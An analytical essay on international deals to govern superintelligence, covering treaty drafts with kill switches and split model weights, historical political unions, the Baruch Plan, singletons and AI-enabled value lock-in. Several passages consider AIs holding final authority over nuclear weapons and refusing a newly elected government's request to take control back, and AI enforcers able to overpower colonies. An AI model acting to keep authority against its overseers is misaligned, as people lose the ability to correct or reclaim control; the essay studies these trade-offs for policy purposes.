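Governments could build a joint system themselves before their AIs were able to arrange one. In *AI 2027*, diplomats consider a single international research project in December 2027. The proposal fails because neither country wants to look as if it is giving in and neither trusts technical checks to guarantee the other's honesty.

The philosopher William MacAskill has drafted a treaty for such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively favours the idea, though he expects many of the details to be wrong. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one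 or more companies to develop AGI and ban the largest training runs outside the project.

America would hold 52 percent of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could therefore block a major decision.

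The draft also tries to stop America from seizing the project once it succeeds. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the AI's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This would protect the stored file better than a running copy, because a model has to be usable wherever it runs.

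This would be a settlement between America and its allies more than one between America and China. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes America would not accept its membership, and leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later. The founders would hold 67 percent of the votes, so the other countries together could not block a major decision.

If China stayed out but stopped training leading models, it would get restricted access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the profits. The draft reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries that comply, half of it divided equally and half by population. China's share would be about 0.9 percent if every country qualified. Under Forethought's earlier assumption that each country values resources logarithmically, this share would be worth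 accepting if China thought America had a slightly better than even chance of winning a race outright. If China valued every unit of resources equally, it would refuse unless its own chance of winning was below 1 percent.

China would also have to trust the promise about its sovereignty. It would have no kill switch and no part of the weights, so it would depend on America's allies to restrain America. A project that gave China both would be a better settlement, but it would be much harder to get through Congress.

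### A shared superintelligence with two sets of values

In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Oscar Delaney suggests that the United States and China build a "consensus" superintelligence together. One version would give each country some influence in the AI's "moral parliament". A moral parliament is a method from philosophy for deciding under moral uncertainty, in which imaginary delegates for different moral views negotiate and vote. Here some delegates would represent American values and others Chinese ones.

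Delaney prefers this plan to dividing up space between two powers, because they might keep threatening each other or waste resources in a rush to claim territory. A single AI could also trade between the two sets of values more easily than two separate AIs. Delaney doesn't think the plan is much less feasible than a deal to divide resources, since that deal might need a jointly built AI to enforce it anyway. Still, the plan is far outside what politicians would consider today.

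In the version Delaney likes better, the countries would agree on some basic moral principles, or only on a process of moral reflection, instead of fixing their shares of influence. They would teach the AI from a jointly chosen curriculum that included plenty of Western and Chinese texts, and the AI would then do as it saw fit. Each government presumably believes that its own values are right, so each should expect an AI that reflects well to agree with it.

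This disagreement can make the deal more attractive to both sides. Suppose each government cares only about how much influence its present values will have. An equal split of the moral parliament gives each 0.5. If American leaders think there is a 0.7 chance that the AI will come to share their values, and Chinese leaders think the same about theirs, each expects 0.7 from the curriculum. These expectations add up to 1.4, more than the 1 available, only because the two sides disagree about whose values the AI will adopt.

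Both sides can gain from the disagreement even if one is less confident. Suppose the Americans put their chance at 0.9 and the Chinese put theirs at 0.3. China would refuse to stake everything on the curriculum. But the two could let the AI's reflection decide half of the influence, and guarantee China 0.4 of the total and America 0.1. America would then expect 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and China would expect 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Both expect more than the 0.5 they would get from an equal split. Such a bet can benefit both whenever their probabilities add up to more than 1.

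The gain may be illusory, like the one in Critch's cake bet, since at least one side must be overconfident. The case for the curriculum is better if the leaders want the AI to do what is right even when that differs from what they now believe. Such a government wouldn't lose if the AI rejected its doctrine for good reasons, and two such governments would have little left to fight about, as long as both trusted the reflection. But a ruling party whose authority rests on its doctrine is unlikely to take this attitude.

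The dispute could shift to the choice of texts, because each side would want a curriculum that favoured it. Developers would also want to train smaller models on the curriculum first, to see what values they ended up with. If nine out of ten turned out liberal, China would think the superintelligence less likely to share its values and might withdraw. The governments could sign before they saw any results, but they would be promising to build a superintelligence without knowing whether the method worked. A clause that let them stop for safety reasons would give whichever side seemed to be losing an excuse to leave.

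### Agreeing not to build it yet

Michael Dickens replied to Delaney that if the United States and China were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, they should agree not to build it until there was a broad consensus that they knew how to build it safely. A global agreement on what it should do could come later.

An agreement not to build superintelligence should probably come before a joint project to build one. Both require each country to find out what the other's chips are doing, since either could run a secret project of its own. A joint superintelligence also requires both countries to trust a system whose goals nobody can yet verify.

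However, a ban doesn't settle who will control superintelligence once the ban ends, so the rivals still have reason to settle some of the terms early, while both are unsure who would win. Delaney's plan and Dickens's are compatible to this extent, and Delaney counts a slower pace and more investment in safety among the benefits of a joint project.

Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, suggested that the parties could agree early on general principles of exchange only, and let wiser people in the future interpret them fairly. This would suit two countries that expect to learn a great deal during a ban. They would still have to agree now on who will interpret the principles, because the country that is ahead by then will have the most to gain from a favourable reading.

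## Political unions and federations as precedents

A joint superintelligence would put rival governments under an authority that neither controlled alone. A few states have accepted something similar by merging their armies and treasuries with a neighbour's. Their experience gives some idea of when governments will agree to this and how well promises to the weaker partner are kept afterwards.

### Armies, taxes and exit

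| | Who controls the armies | Who collects taxes | Can a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alliance** | Each member | Each member | Yes, often after a notice period |
| **Confederation** | Mostly the members | The members, which send money to a common body | Usually, in practice |
| **Federation** | Mainly the central government | Both levels of government | Usually only if the others consent |
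| **Full union** | The central government | The central government | Only if the central government allows it |

Some arrangements, such as the European Union, don't fit into one row. The EU makes laws that bind people in every member country, as a federation does, but its members keep their armies and nearly all of their taxes, and they can leave.

States further down the table are more closely united and have less to fall back on if they feel cheated. An ally still has its own army, but a member of a full union may have only the promises its partners made when it joined.

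### Why states unite

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that a federation begins as a bargain between politicians. Those who offer it want to expand their territory without conquest, usually to meet a military or diplomatic threat or to prepare for aggression of their own, while those who accept it want protection or a share of the gains. Volden (2004), in *Origin, Operation, and Significance*, calls these leaders' concerns expansionist and militaristic. Many scholars have since rejected Riker's claim that a military threat is necessary, and Filippov (2005), in *Riker and Federalism*, complains that they dismissed the rest of the theory too quickly. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't explain why threatened states would federate rather than form an alliance and keep their independence.

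Joseph Parent sets a stricter condition in *Uniting States*. He calls unions "the balancing coalitions of last resort", which leaders can create only when they face an especially serious threat. The threat must be "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared" (quoted in Schwartz 2019, *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*). A brief threat would justify only an alliance, and a threat to only one state would leave the other with little reason to give up its sovereignty.

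Chad Rector's explanation, in *Federations*, is closest to the commitment problem. Suppose a small state earns 10 units a year by itself. In a customs union with a large neighbour it would earn 14, but it would have to close some factories and build others to serve the neighbour's market. If the neighbour then shut it out, it would earn only 4. The neighbour could therefore demand 5 units a year to keep the market open. The small state would pay, because it would still have 9 instead of 4, but that is less than the 10 it earned before joining. A small state that foresees this will refuse the customs union, but it might accept a federal constitution that forbids its neighbour to close the market.

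On this account, the vulnerable partner is the one that insists on closer union. Rector also argues that Prussia and Buenos Aires built Germany and Argentina largely through federal contracts, not conquest. Prussia had about three-fifths of the German Empire's people in 1871 but took only 17 of the 58 votes in its federal council. Prussia gave up less than this suggests, since 14 votes could block constitutional changes.

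The theories of Parent and Rector are compatible. A shared threat can make cooperation valuable, while the risk of extortion makes loose cooperation unsafe. But Rector's theory works only if a constitution is harder to break than a treaty, and the evidence from the cases is mixed on that.

### Four unions compared

| | Earlier rivalry | Relative size | Outside threat | Guarantees to the weaker side | Outcome |
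|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **England and Scotland, 1707** | Centuries of war, but one monarch since 1603 | England had about five times as many people | France, which backed a rival claimant to the throne | Scottish law, courts and church | Still united, after risings in 1715 and 1745 |
| **United States, 1787** | Disputes over trade and land between former allies | Virginia had about twelve times as many people as Delaware | Britain and Spain | Equal votes in the Senate; protections for slavery | Civil war, 1861–65, then reunion |
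| **Egypt and Syria, 1958** | Little | Egypt had at least five times as many people | Israel and Western powers | Very few | Syria left in 1961 |
| **European Coal and Steel Community, 1951** | Three Franco-German wars since 1870 | France and West Germany were similar | The Soviet Union | A common court and a council of governments | Grew into the European Union; members kept their armies |

The Scottish case shows how much a guarantee depends on who interprets it. Scotland agreed to union after it had lost a large part of its capital in a failed colony in Panama and the English parliament had threatened to block its main exports unless it negotiated. In return for giving up its own parliament, it received money, free trade with England and its colonies, and a promise to protect its church. But it had only 45 of the 558 seats in the new House of Commons, too few to enforce that promise. In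 1712 Parliament restored landowners' right to choose Scottish church ministers, which many in the church considered a breach of the union. A year later, a motion in the House of Lords to dissolve the union failed by four votes. Scotland stayed and eventually prospered.

The American states gave each other stronger guarantees. Under their first constitution, Congress could only ask the states for money, and they often didn't pay. The constitution of 1787 let the federal government tax people directly and raise an army. In return, small states received equal votes in the Senate, which no state can lose without its consent, and that promise has held. Slaveholders also won protections for slavery, at the expense of people who had no part in the bargain. Those protections relied partly on the slave states' political strength, which later declined.

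By 1860 there were 18 free states and 15 slave states, and Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without any electoral votes from the South. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment to protect slavery permanently in the states that had it. None of the seven states that had already seceded came back, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. Many of those states' leaders also wanted slavery to expand, so distrust of the amendment wasn't the only reason they stayed out. Still, the seceding states resemble Powell's declining power, which fights before its position gets worse, and here the shift in power took place inside a union.

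The United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria, began at Syria's request. Schwartz argues that internal security threats and leaders' personal incentives can also cause unions, and uses this case as evidence against Parent. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, insisted on a full merger and the dissolution of Syria's political parties, so Syrians had few ways to object when Egyptians came to dominate the government. In September 1961 officers in Damascus staged a coup and took Syria out of the union, and Nasser chose not to fight. Syria could leave because it still had army units that would obey Syrian officers, and because Israel lay between the two halves of the country.

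European integration is the only one of the four that joined major powers of similar strength soon after they had fought each other. It began with coal and steel, which France and West Germany both needed to make weapons. An independent High Authority supervised the two industries and could tax them. This is the most encouraging precedent for a deal that starts with a single input, such as AI chips. But West Germany was a defeated country under occupation, with no army, and American troops protected both sides. Six governments agreed to create a common European army, but the French National Assembly refused to ratify the treaty in 1954. Persuasion's *Out of Many, One Europe* describes how the 2008 financial crisis and the 2015 refugee crisis later strained the common institutions. Britain voted to leave in 2016 and left peacefully in 2020, which was easier because it had kept its own army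 and currency.

### Britain's offer to France in 1940

On 16 June 1940, with the German army in Paris, the British government offered France a complete union. The two countries would have a single war cabinet, common citizenship, and joint control of defence, foreign policy and the economy. Britain mainly feared that a separate French armistice might give Germany the French fleet. Earlier that day, it had said it would release France from a promise not to make peace alone, but only if the fleet sailed to British ports.

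The French prime minister, Paul Reynaud, welcomed the offer, but most of his cabinet did not. Some ministers suspected a plan to turn France into a British dominion and take over its colonies. Others expected Britain to fall within weeks, and Marshal Pétain reportedly compared the union to a merger with a corpse. Reynaud resigned that evening, and Pétain asked Germany for an armistice.

Britain and France both faced an extreme threat, but not equally. Britain still had the Channel and a navy, while France had almost lost. The offer also came too late for anyone to work out the terms or prepare the public. A country that proposes a merger only when its rival is about to win an AI race may get the same response.

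### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written largely by experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), these experts thought inspections would not be enough. They wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that if the scheme collapsed, no country would be left far behind. A US Department of Energy history (OSTI) adds that the report deliberately left out penalties because they might have suggested distrust of the Soviet Union.

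Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan, put penalties back in. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared secretly, so he ruled out any veto over punishment. America would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the controls were working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal five days later. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States refused to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

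Each country's plan put more of the risk on the other. The American plan started with a survey of uranium supplies. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were America's ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that it would have to give up both before America gave up anything. Suppose each side would gain 0.2 from a completed deal. If the deal collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would lose 0.1 under the American plan because it had revealed its secrets, while America would lose 0.4 under the Soviet plan because it had destroyed its bombs. The Soviet Union should then start the American plan only if it thought the chance of completion was above one-third, and America should start the Soviet plan only if it thought the chance was above two-thirds. Smaller steps would have reduced both risks, but a country can't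 make the location of a plant secret again after revealing it.

Soviet leaders also objected to how much the authority could do inside their country. In March 1947, Gromyko told the Security Council that his country could not hand its economy to a body with an unfriendly majority or give inspectors unlimited access, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947). Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given America enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

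The veto was probably the least important issue, although it attracted the most attention. If a great power had broken the agreement, the only real sanction would have been war, which other countries could have started whatever the Security Council decided. Neither plan could have made the threat of war much more credible.

In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented their adoption. Better terms would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials saw little need to compromise because they expected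 their nuclear monopoly to last for years. It ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949.

*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for superintelligence than a single powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than the plan proposed, supports this to some extent. But partial measures came too late to prevent the arms race, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the episode is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed its outcome.

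### What the successful cases leave out

Studying only the unions that formed can make a cause look more powerful than it is. Suppose 100 pairs of states faced a severe, lasting and shared threat and 3 of those pairs united, while none of 1,000 unthreatened pairs did. Someone who studied only the three unions would see that all of them had faced a threat and might expect the next threat to produce a union, even though 97 percent of the threatened pairs stayed apart.

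Schwartz accuses Parent of biasing the findings by leaving out valid cases of political union, including the United Arab Republic. Even the five cases Parent chose are not very reassuring. Sweden and Norway separated in 1905, and Gran Colombia, which covered much of northern South America, broke up around 1830. Switzerland adopted its federal constitution in 1848 after a short civil war, and the United States fought a long one. Europe, the fifth case, has not merged its armies.

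### How far the precedents apply to AI

None of these unions joined two armed great powers that were each other's main rival. The partners were unequal, or already allies, or one of them had just lost a war. Most also had existing ties to build on. England and Scotland shared a monarch for a century before their parliaments merged, and the American states had fought for independence together. Rivals in an AI race might have only a few years to develop such ties.

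The danger of losing control of AI resembles the lasting, shared threat that Parent's theory requires. Unlike a hostile army, though, it comes from the rivals' own projects, and they could reduce it by stopping those projects without merging. In 1946, the similar danger of nuclear war led American officials to propose a radical plan, which shows that such ideas can become policy. But most of those officials didn't fear an arms race enough to make real sacrifices, and Stalin doesn't seem to have feared one.

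Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons why AI may be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop it, its supply chain is harder to restrict without disrupting industry, and its dangers are less obvious. A country that can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. But today's great powers know more about each other than America and the Soviet Union did, and their interests are less opposed.

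The lesson about shifting power probably does apply to AI. Guarantees were fragile when they depended on the weaker side keeping its share of votes, as slaveholders found, or on a legislature that the stronger side controlled, as the Scots found. A joint AI project between governments could have both weaknesses. Two AI systems that merged completely would avoid some of these problems, because once both had handed over everything and shut down, no group would remain that could withdraw half of the union, as the Syrian officers did.

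The largest difference is that nobody could inspect or design the motives of the earlier authorities. The negotiators of 1707 could write a promise to the Scottish church into law, but they couldn't choose what later members of Parliament would want. The builders of a joint AI might be able to give it the goal of keeping such a promise, if they had reliable methods for setting an AI's goals and checking the result. They would have to be right that the methods were reliable. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed supplying countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, which later proved technically impossible.

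## Whether a negotiated merger is a singleton that locks in values

Britain after 1707 and the United States after 1787 still had foreign rivals, but a merger between the world's strongest governments or AI systems might leave none. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an outcome a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

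World government is only one kind of singleton. A superintelligent machine could be another, even if it only enforced a few background conditions and people hardly noticed it. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

### Four settlements and one definition

| Settlement | Is there one agency at the top? | Can it prevent threats to its position? | Is it a singleton? |
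|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual hostages, no central body** | No, each side decides for itself | No, each side stays vulnerable on purpose | No |
| **Neutral enforcer with narrow rules** | Only on what the rules cover | Only if it is stronger than all the signatories together | Depends on its strength and on who can change its rules |
| **Joint successor** | Yes | Yes, if no outsider can resist it | Yes, on the same condition |
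| **Separate agents with shared values** | Only in a broad sense | Only if they would really unite against a deviant | Unclear |

In an earlier example, two countries each had 10 units of military strength, and an enforcer with 3 could protect either from the other. The two countries could abolish that enforcer if they acted together, so it would not be supreme. An enforcer with 25 units could resist both at once. Judging by Bostrom's example of an unobtrusive machine, it would count as a singleton even if it only prevented wars. But if its design obliged it to accept any new rule that both governments approved, it would have supreme force while the governments made the highest decisions. Bostrom doesn't explain which of these matters more in deciding whether it is a singleton.

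A joint successor would more clearly be a singleton. It would be one even if it gave American and Chinese values separate delegates in a moral parliament, because Bostrom allows a singleton to contain many agents with different goals. But it wouldn't be one if Russia kept nuclear weapons that the successor couldn't stop.

Shared values are the hardest case. Bostrom accepts that if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, the cultures and their values would together form an "agency" in his sense. A moral code that told its followers to favour one another could also qualify, but only if it led to coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole world. In 1991 a large coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, partly to uphold the rule that states may not annex their neighbours. The states of 1991 were not a single agency, since they agreed on little else and couldn't have enforced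 the rule in the same way against a nuclear power. AI systems with identical goals would come much closer. No sharp boundary separates agents that share some values from a single agency, and agents that have never had to unite may not know whether they would.

### How AI could make values last

A singleton doesn't have to lock anything in. A democratic world republic could change its laws, and its citizens could change their values. Lock-in can also happen without a singleton, for example if two powers held each other's data centres hostage and each used AI to preserve its own doctrine forever.

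A singleton does make bad decisions harder to correct, because it has no neighbours. Bostrom points out that a state with a ruinous economic system may lose its people to emigration, learn from more successful neighbours or be invaded.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman concluded that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values almost perfectly, and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions of years, or plausibly trillions.

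Human regimes change partly because leaders die and their successors want something else. AI systems don't have to age, and their operators can store copies. If the founders hadn't foreseen a question, the merged institution could start up an old copy and ask it. The institution could also reset systems whose goals had begun to drift. Loyal AI soldiers and police would protect it from coups, and it could keep copies in enough places to survive a natural disaster.

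Keeping the data intact is comparatively easy. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of damage in any year, and once a year the institution repairs every copy to match the majority. A single copy would last about 1,000 years on average. With several copies, the data would be lost only if a majority failed in the same year, which would happen about once in 100 million years with five copies and about once in two quadrillion years with 11. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, and extra copies would not protect against a flaw that they all share.

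Finnveden and colleagues describe what would be possible. Their argument requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their builders intended and an institution strong enough to defend itself. They suggest that most of the world's economic and military powers could create such an institution by agreement, and a negotiated merger might do this.

The terms of the merger affect what would last. An AI that maximizes a fixed compromise between two utility functions would normally resist any change to that compromise. A joint AI built to reflect on ethics would preserve its method of reflection, but its conclusions could still change.

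### Would small agreements keep growing?

*Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements between rivals would "ratchet" towards larger ones, perhaps very fast, and doesn't assume that rivals would settle everything in one grand bargain. It argues that if some agreement is acceptable to everyone, everyone would rather give up their hard power (roughly, the ability to use force) permanently than leave the balance open to future challenge. An AI singleton would then hold that power indefinitely.

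The argument is weaker when the parties disagree about the future. Suppose A and B divide a territory 60–40, and each spends 3% of the territory's value on an army. A permanent settlement would save them 6% in total. But if A expects its share to grow to 70% without a settlement, it expects to have 67% after paying for its army, so it won't settle for less. If B expects the division to stay as it is, it expects to have 37% and won't let A have more than 63%. Both sides will keep their armies, because their forecasts of A's share differ by 10 percentage points and disarming would save only 6.

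Agreements can also break down. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades but collapsed over tensions around Ukraine and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Those treaties had no enforcer. If a neutral force existed to enforce agreements, each weapon a country gave up would make it harder to leave, so the ratchet seems much more plausible from that point on. But the claim gives little reason to think that small agreements would produce such a force in the first place.

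The author limits the claim to hard power. Parties that value a flexible future could leave culture and competition between ideas open, while others would presumably lock in the outcomes they prefer in those areas too.

### Plan A's final handover

In Astral Codex Ten's account, Plan A ends with a settlement that is hard to classify. Once people are very certain that their AI systems are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give the AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes final authority over nuclear weapons. Humans keep the "policy layer", so the American president and the Chinese leader would still make day-to-day decisions. But if somebody attempted a coup and tried to launch the missiles, the AI controlling them would refuse.

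A negotiated merger might not create a single agency. The countries could give their AIs different values, and the AIs would resolve conflicts by bargaining in ways humans couldn't follow. Together the AIs might be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense if those bargains bound all of them, but they would not be if each could still use its own country's weapons against the others.

It is also unclear whether humans could take the authority back. Suppose a newly elected American government asks for control of the missiles. If the AI has to comply, American voters keep final authority over them, and China has to worry about every American election. If the AI refuses, China is safer but the voters have lost control.

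The line between controlling force and setting policy would be hard to maintain, because even collecting taxes ultimately depends on force. AI systems with final authority over force could block almost any policy. Fully aligned systems presumably wouldn't, but people would then be relying on the AIs' goals to preserve human control over policy.

The handover also conflicts with reversibility, which 80,000 Hours lists as one of Plan A's four principles. The plan keeps new data centres easy to destroy for this reason, but after the handover, people who regretted the deal could no longer destroy the data centres without the AIs' cooperation. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments follow Plan A. But a successful handover would remove much of the pressure to hurry. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if the AIs then needed until 2100 to be sure that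 superintelligence was safe, people should let them wait.

### People and countries outside the deal

*Freeing Thucydides* warns that a settlement serves whoever holds power when the parties make it. Leaders whose AI systems were loyal only to them could permanently shut everyone else out while being entirely honest with each other.

A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar argument about any plan that a group of governments and companies would carry out. For every version that spreads power widely, a slightly different version gives the people in charge more power, and they would always do better to choose that one.

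The commenter's example is privacy. According to the essay, Plan A would cap consumer AI that keeps no record of its users' requests at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and AI without that protection at 100 billion, a million times as much. Governments could drop even the small protected part and leave the rest of the deal intact. That could also help lock in a singleton, since Bostrom expects surveillance to be one of the technologies that could make one permanently stable.

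A member of the team behind Plan A replied to the essay that the plan would still work with much more private computing. The team member also argued that the alternatives carry the same risk of authoritarian government, and that Plan A at least gives advanced AI to more companies and countries and lets the public see how developers train it. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers an open race, but it doesn't give governments a reason to keep the protections once they control the system.

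Other countries would have little say. Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in exchange for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. It says including them would be a nice gesture but isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI.

Forethought argues that voluntary deals improve the prospects of everyone who makes them and hurt nobody else. That may be true of two people who insure each other's wealth, but a treaty that divided all future resources between the United States and China would also bind the roughly four-fifths of humanity who live elsewhere. They might do no worse than if one country won everything, but that is a very low standard.

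The two countries could share with the rest of the world and lose little. In Forethought's model, an even split raises each country's utility from 2 to about 3.70. If each then gave away a tenth of its 5,000 units, its utility would fall by only about 0.05, less than 3 percent of what it had gained. But neither has to share with a country that can't disrupt the deal. The final shares would depend heavily on who had weapons and AI chips when the deal was signed, and would bind people born long afterwards.

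### The case for settling early

Without a deal, the winner of a race could still lock in its own values if it can impose its terms. Bostrom points out that a singleton created before anyone has a decisive lead could distribute the benefits more equally than one formed by the winner.

Forethought adds that a single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone and leave them nowhere to go. If even two systems survived, people could compare them, and moral trade would be possible. In a moral trade, parties with different values each do something that the other considers important, as in the earlier example of the forest and library planets.

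The benefit of diversity depends partly on this trade. Suppose someone thinks forests and libraries are equally likely to be what matters. A future with only one of them has an even chance of being worth 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. Dividing the planets equally guarantees 0.5, which is safer but no better on average. If the two sides trade and put both on every planet, the future is worth 0.8 whichever view is right.

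But trades need enforcement, which is harder over long distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes two people in different galaxies who each agree to spend resources on what the other values. If one cheats, the other might not find out for two million years. The paper proposes putting a superintelligent AI, or "nightwatchman", on every probe that leaves the solar system. It would be strong enough to overpower the colony that the probe founded. It would stop people from seizing other colonies' resources, destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale, and could enforce contracts if the parties wished. Otherwise it would let the colony govern itself.

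The nightwatchmen would preserve many ways of life by making one set of rules almost impossible to escape. The proposal accepts that this would be lock-in, but argues that it may be close to the least lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe.

### The danger of deciding too soon

The main objection to early deals is that the parties don't yet know what they are giving up. Forethought's example is the privatization of Russian industry in the 1990s. The government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, but most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about share markets. They sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. A poor country that sold its claim to resources in space could make the same mistake, and might have no way to earn the claim back.

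Forethought therefore suggests limits on early deals between individuals. People might have to show that they understood the deal before signing, and might be allowed to stake no more than, say, 10 percent of their claim on future resources.

A similar cap could work well for states. Suppose the United States and China divide only 1,000 of the 10,000 future units, 500 each, and race for the other 9,000. At even odds, each ends up with either 9,500 units or 500. If utility is logarithmic, as Forethought assumes, each country's expected utility is about 3.34, compared with 2 for an unrestricted race and 3.70 for an even split. Guaranteeing each country 5 percent of the total therefore provides almost four-fifths of the benefit of dividing everything. It also reduces the difference in utility between winning and losing from 4 to about 1.3, so both have less reason to race recklessly. But the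 loser keeps its 500 units only if something stops the winner from taking them, and the cap doesn't help a country that values every unit equally.

Another safeguard is to limit what a deal covers. Forethought suggests that early deals could settle who owns resources but not how the owners will use them. This would leave more room for values to change, though permanent ownership could still lock in an unequal distribution of power.

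Voiding clauses are harder to apply between states than between people. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, and Forethought would allow broader grounds for voiding early deals. But the shares in a settlement between armed rivals reflect what each could win in a war. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one state obtained it by an unlawful threat of force. A judge who interpreted this strictly might cancel a deal that had prevented a war, and a country that had gained an advantage since signing would have every reason to request the cancellation.

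### Can the parties reopen a deal without losing it?

Forethought acknowledges that an expiring deal could start a new race for the strongest bargaining position. Whether reopening a deal revives the commitment problem depends on who controls the weapons during the talks and what happens if the talks fail.

Suppose A and B have agreed to split the total value 60–40, and 20 years later A would win a war with probability 0.95. Each side would lose 0.1 of the total value by fighting. If the treaty expires and both sides get their armies back, A expects 0.85 from a war, so B can't get more than 0.15 from a new deal. If an enforcer keeps the weapons, and the old terms apply until both sides accept new ones, B can hold on to its 0.4 however strong A's economy has become. A deal that can be reopened by mutual consent can therefore solve the commitment problem. But either side can block a change,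 so excluded countries could wait forever for a share.

The parties could let an independent panel revise the terms within limits. When they signed, both preferred war less than any division that gave A a share of between 0.5 and 0.7. If the panel could move the border only within that range, it would never leave either side worse off than that side had expected a war to leave it. The parties would have to trust the panel not to exceed its powers, and trust the enforcer to stop it if it tried.

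Forethought's nightwatchman proposal has the same difficulty. It would let legitimate authorities update the rules, for example after a vote. A bad rule could block moral progress if updates were too hard, but if they were too easy, someone could rewrite the rules to escape them. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, but this would leave nobody to prevent extreme suffering within a galaxy.

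Using several designs would reduce the chance that a shared flaw leaves every colony unprotected, but increase the chance that some colonies are unprotected. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, the chance that all of them are unprotected is 1 percent. With ten independent designs, it is almost impossible for all of them to fail, but the chance that at least one will is nearly 10 percent. Using several designs is safer if a flaw endangers only the colonies that use the design, but much more dangerous if a single rogue colony could destroy the rest.

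A settlement could also leave part of the prize unassigned. In the original territorial dispute, A would accept any share above 0.5 and B any share above 0.3, so they could set aside almost 0.2 for excluded countries and future claims and still both prefer the deal to war. Rivals who cared only about themselves would divide that part too, so pressure to set it aside would have to come from their own citizens or from countries with something the rivals needed, such as chip factories.
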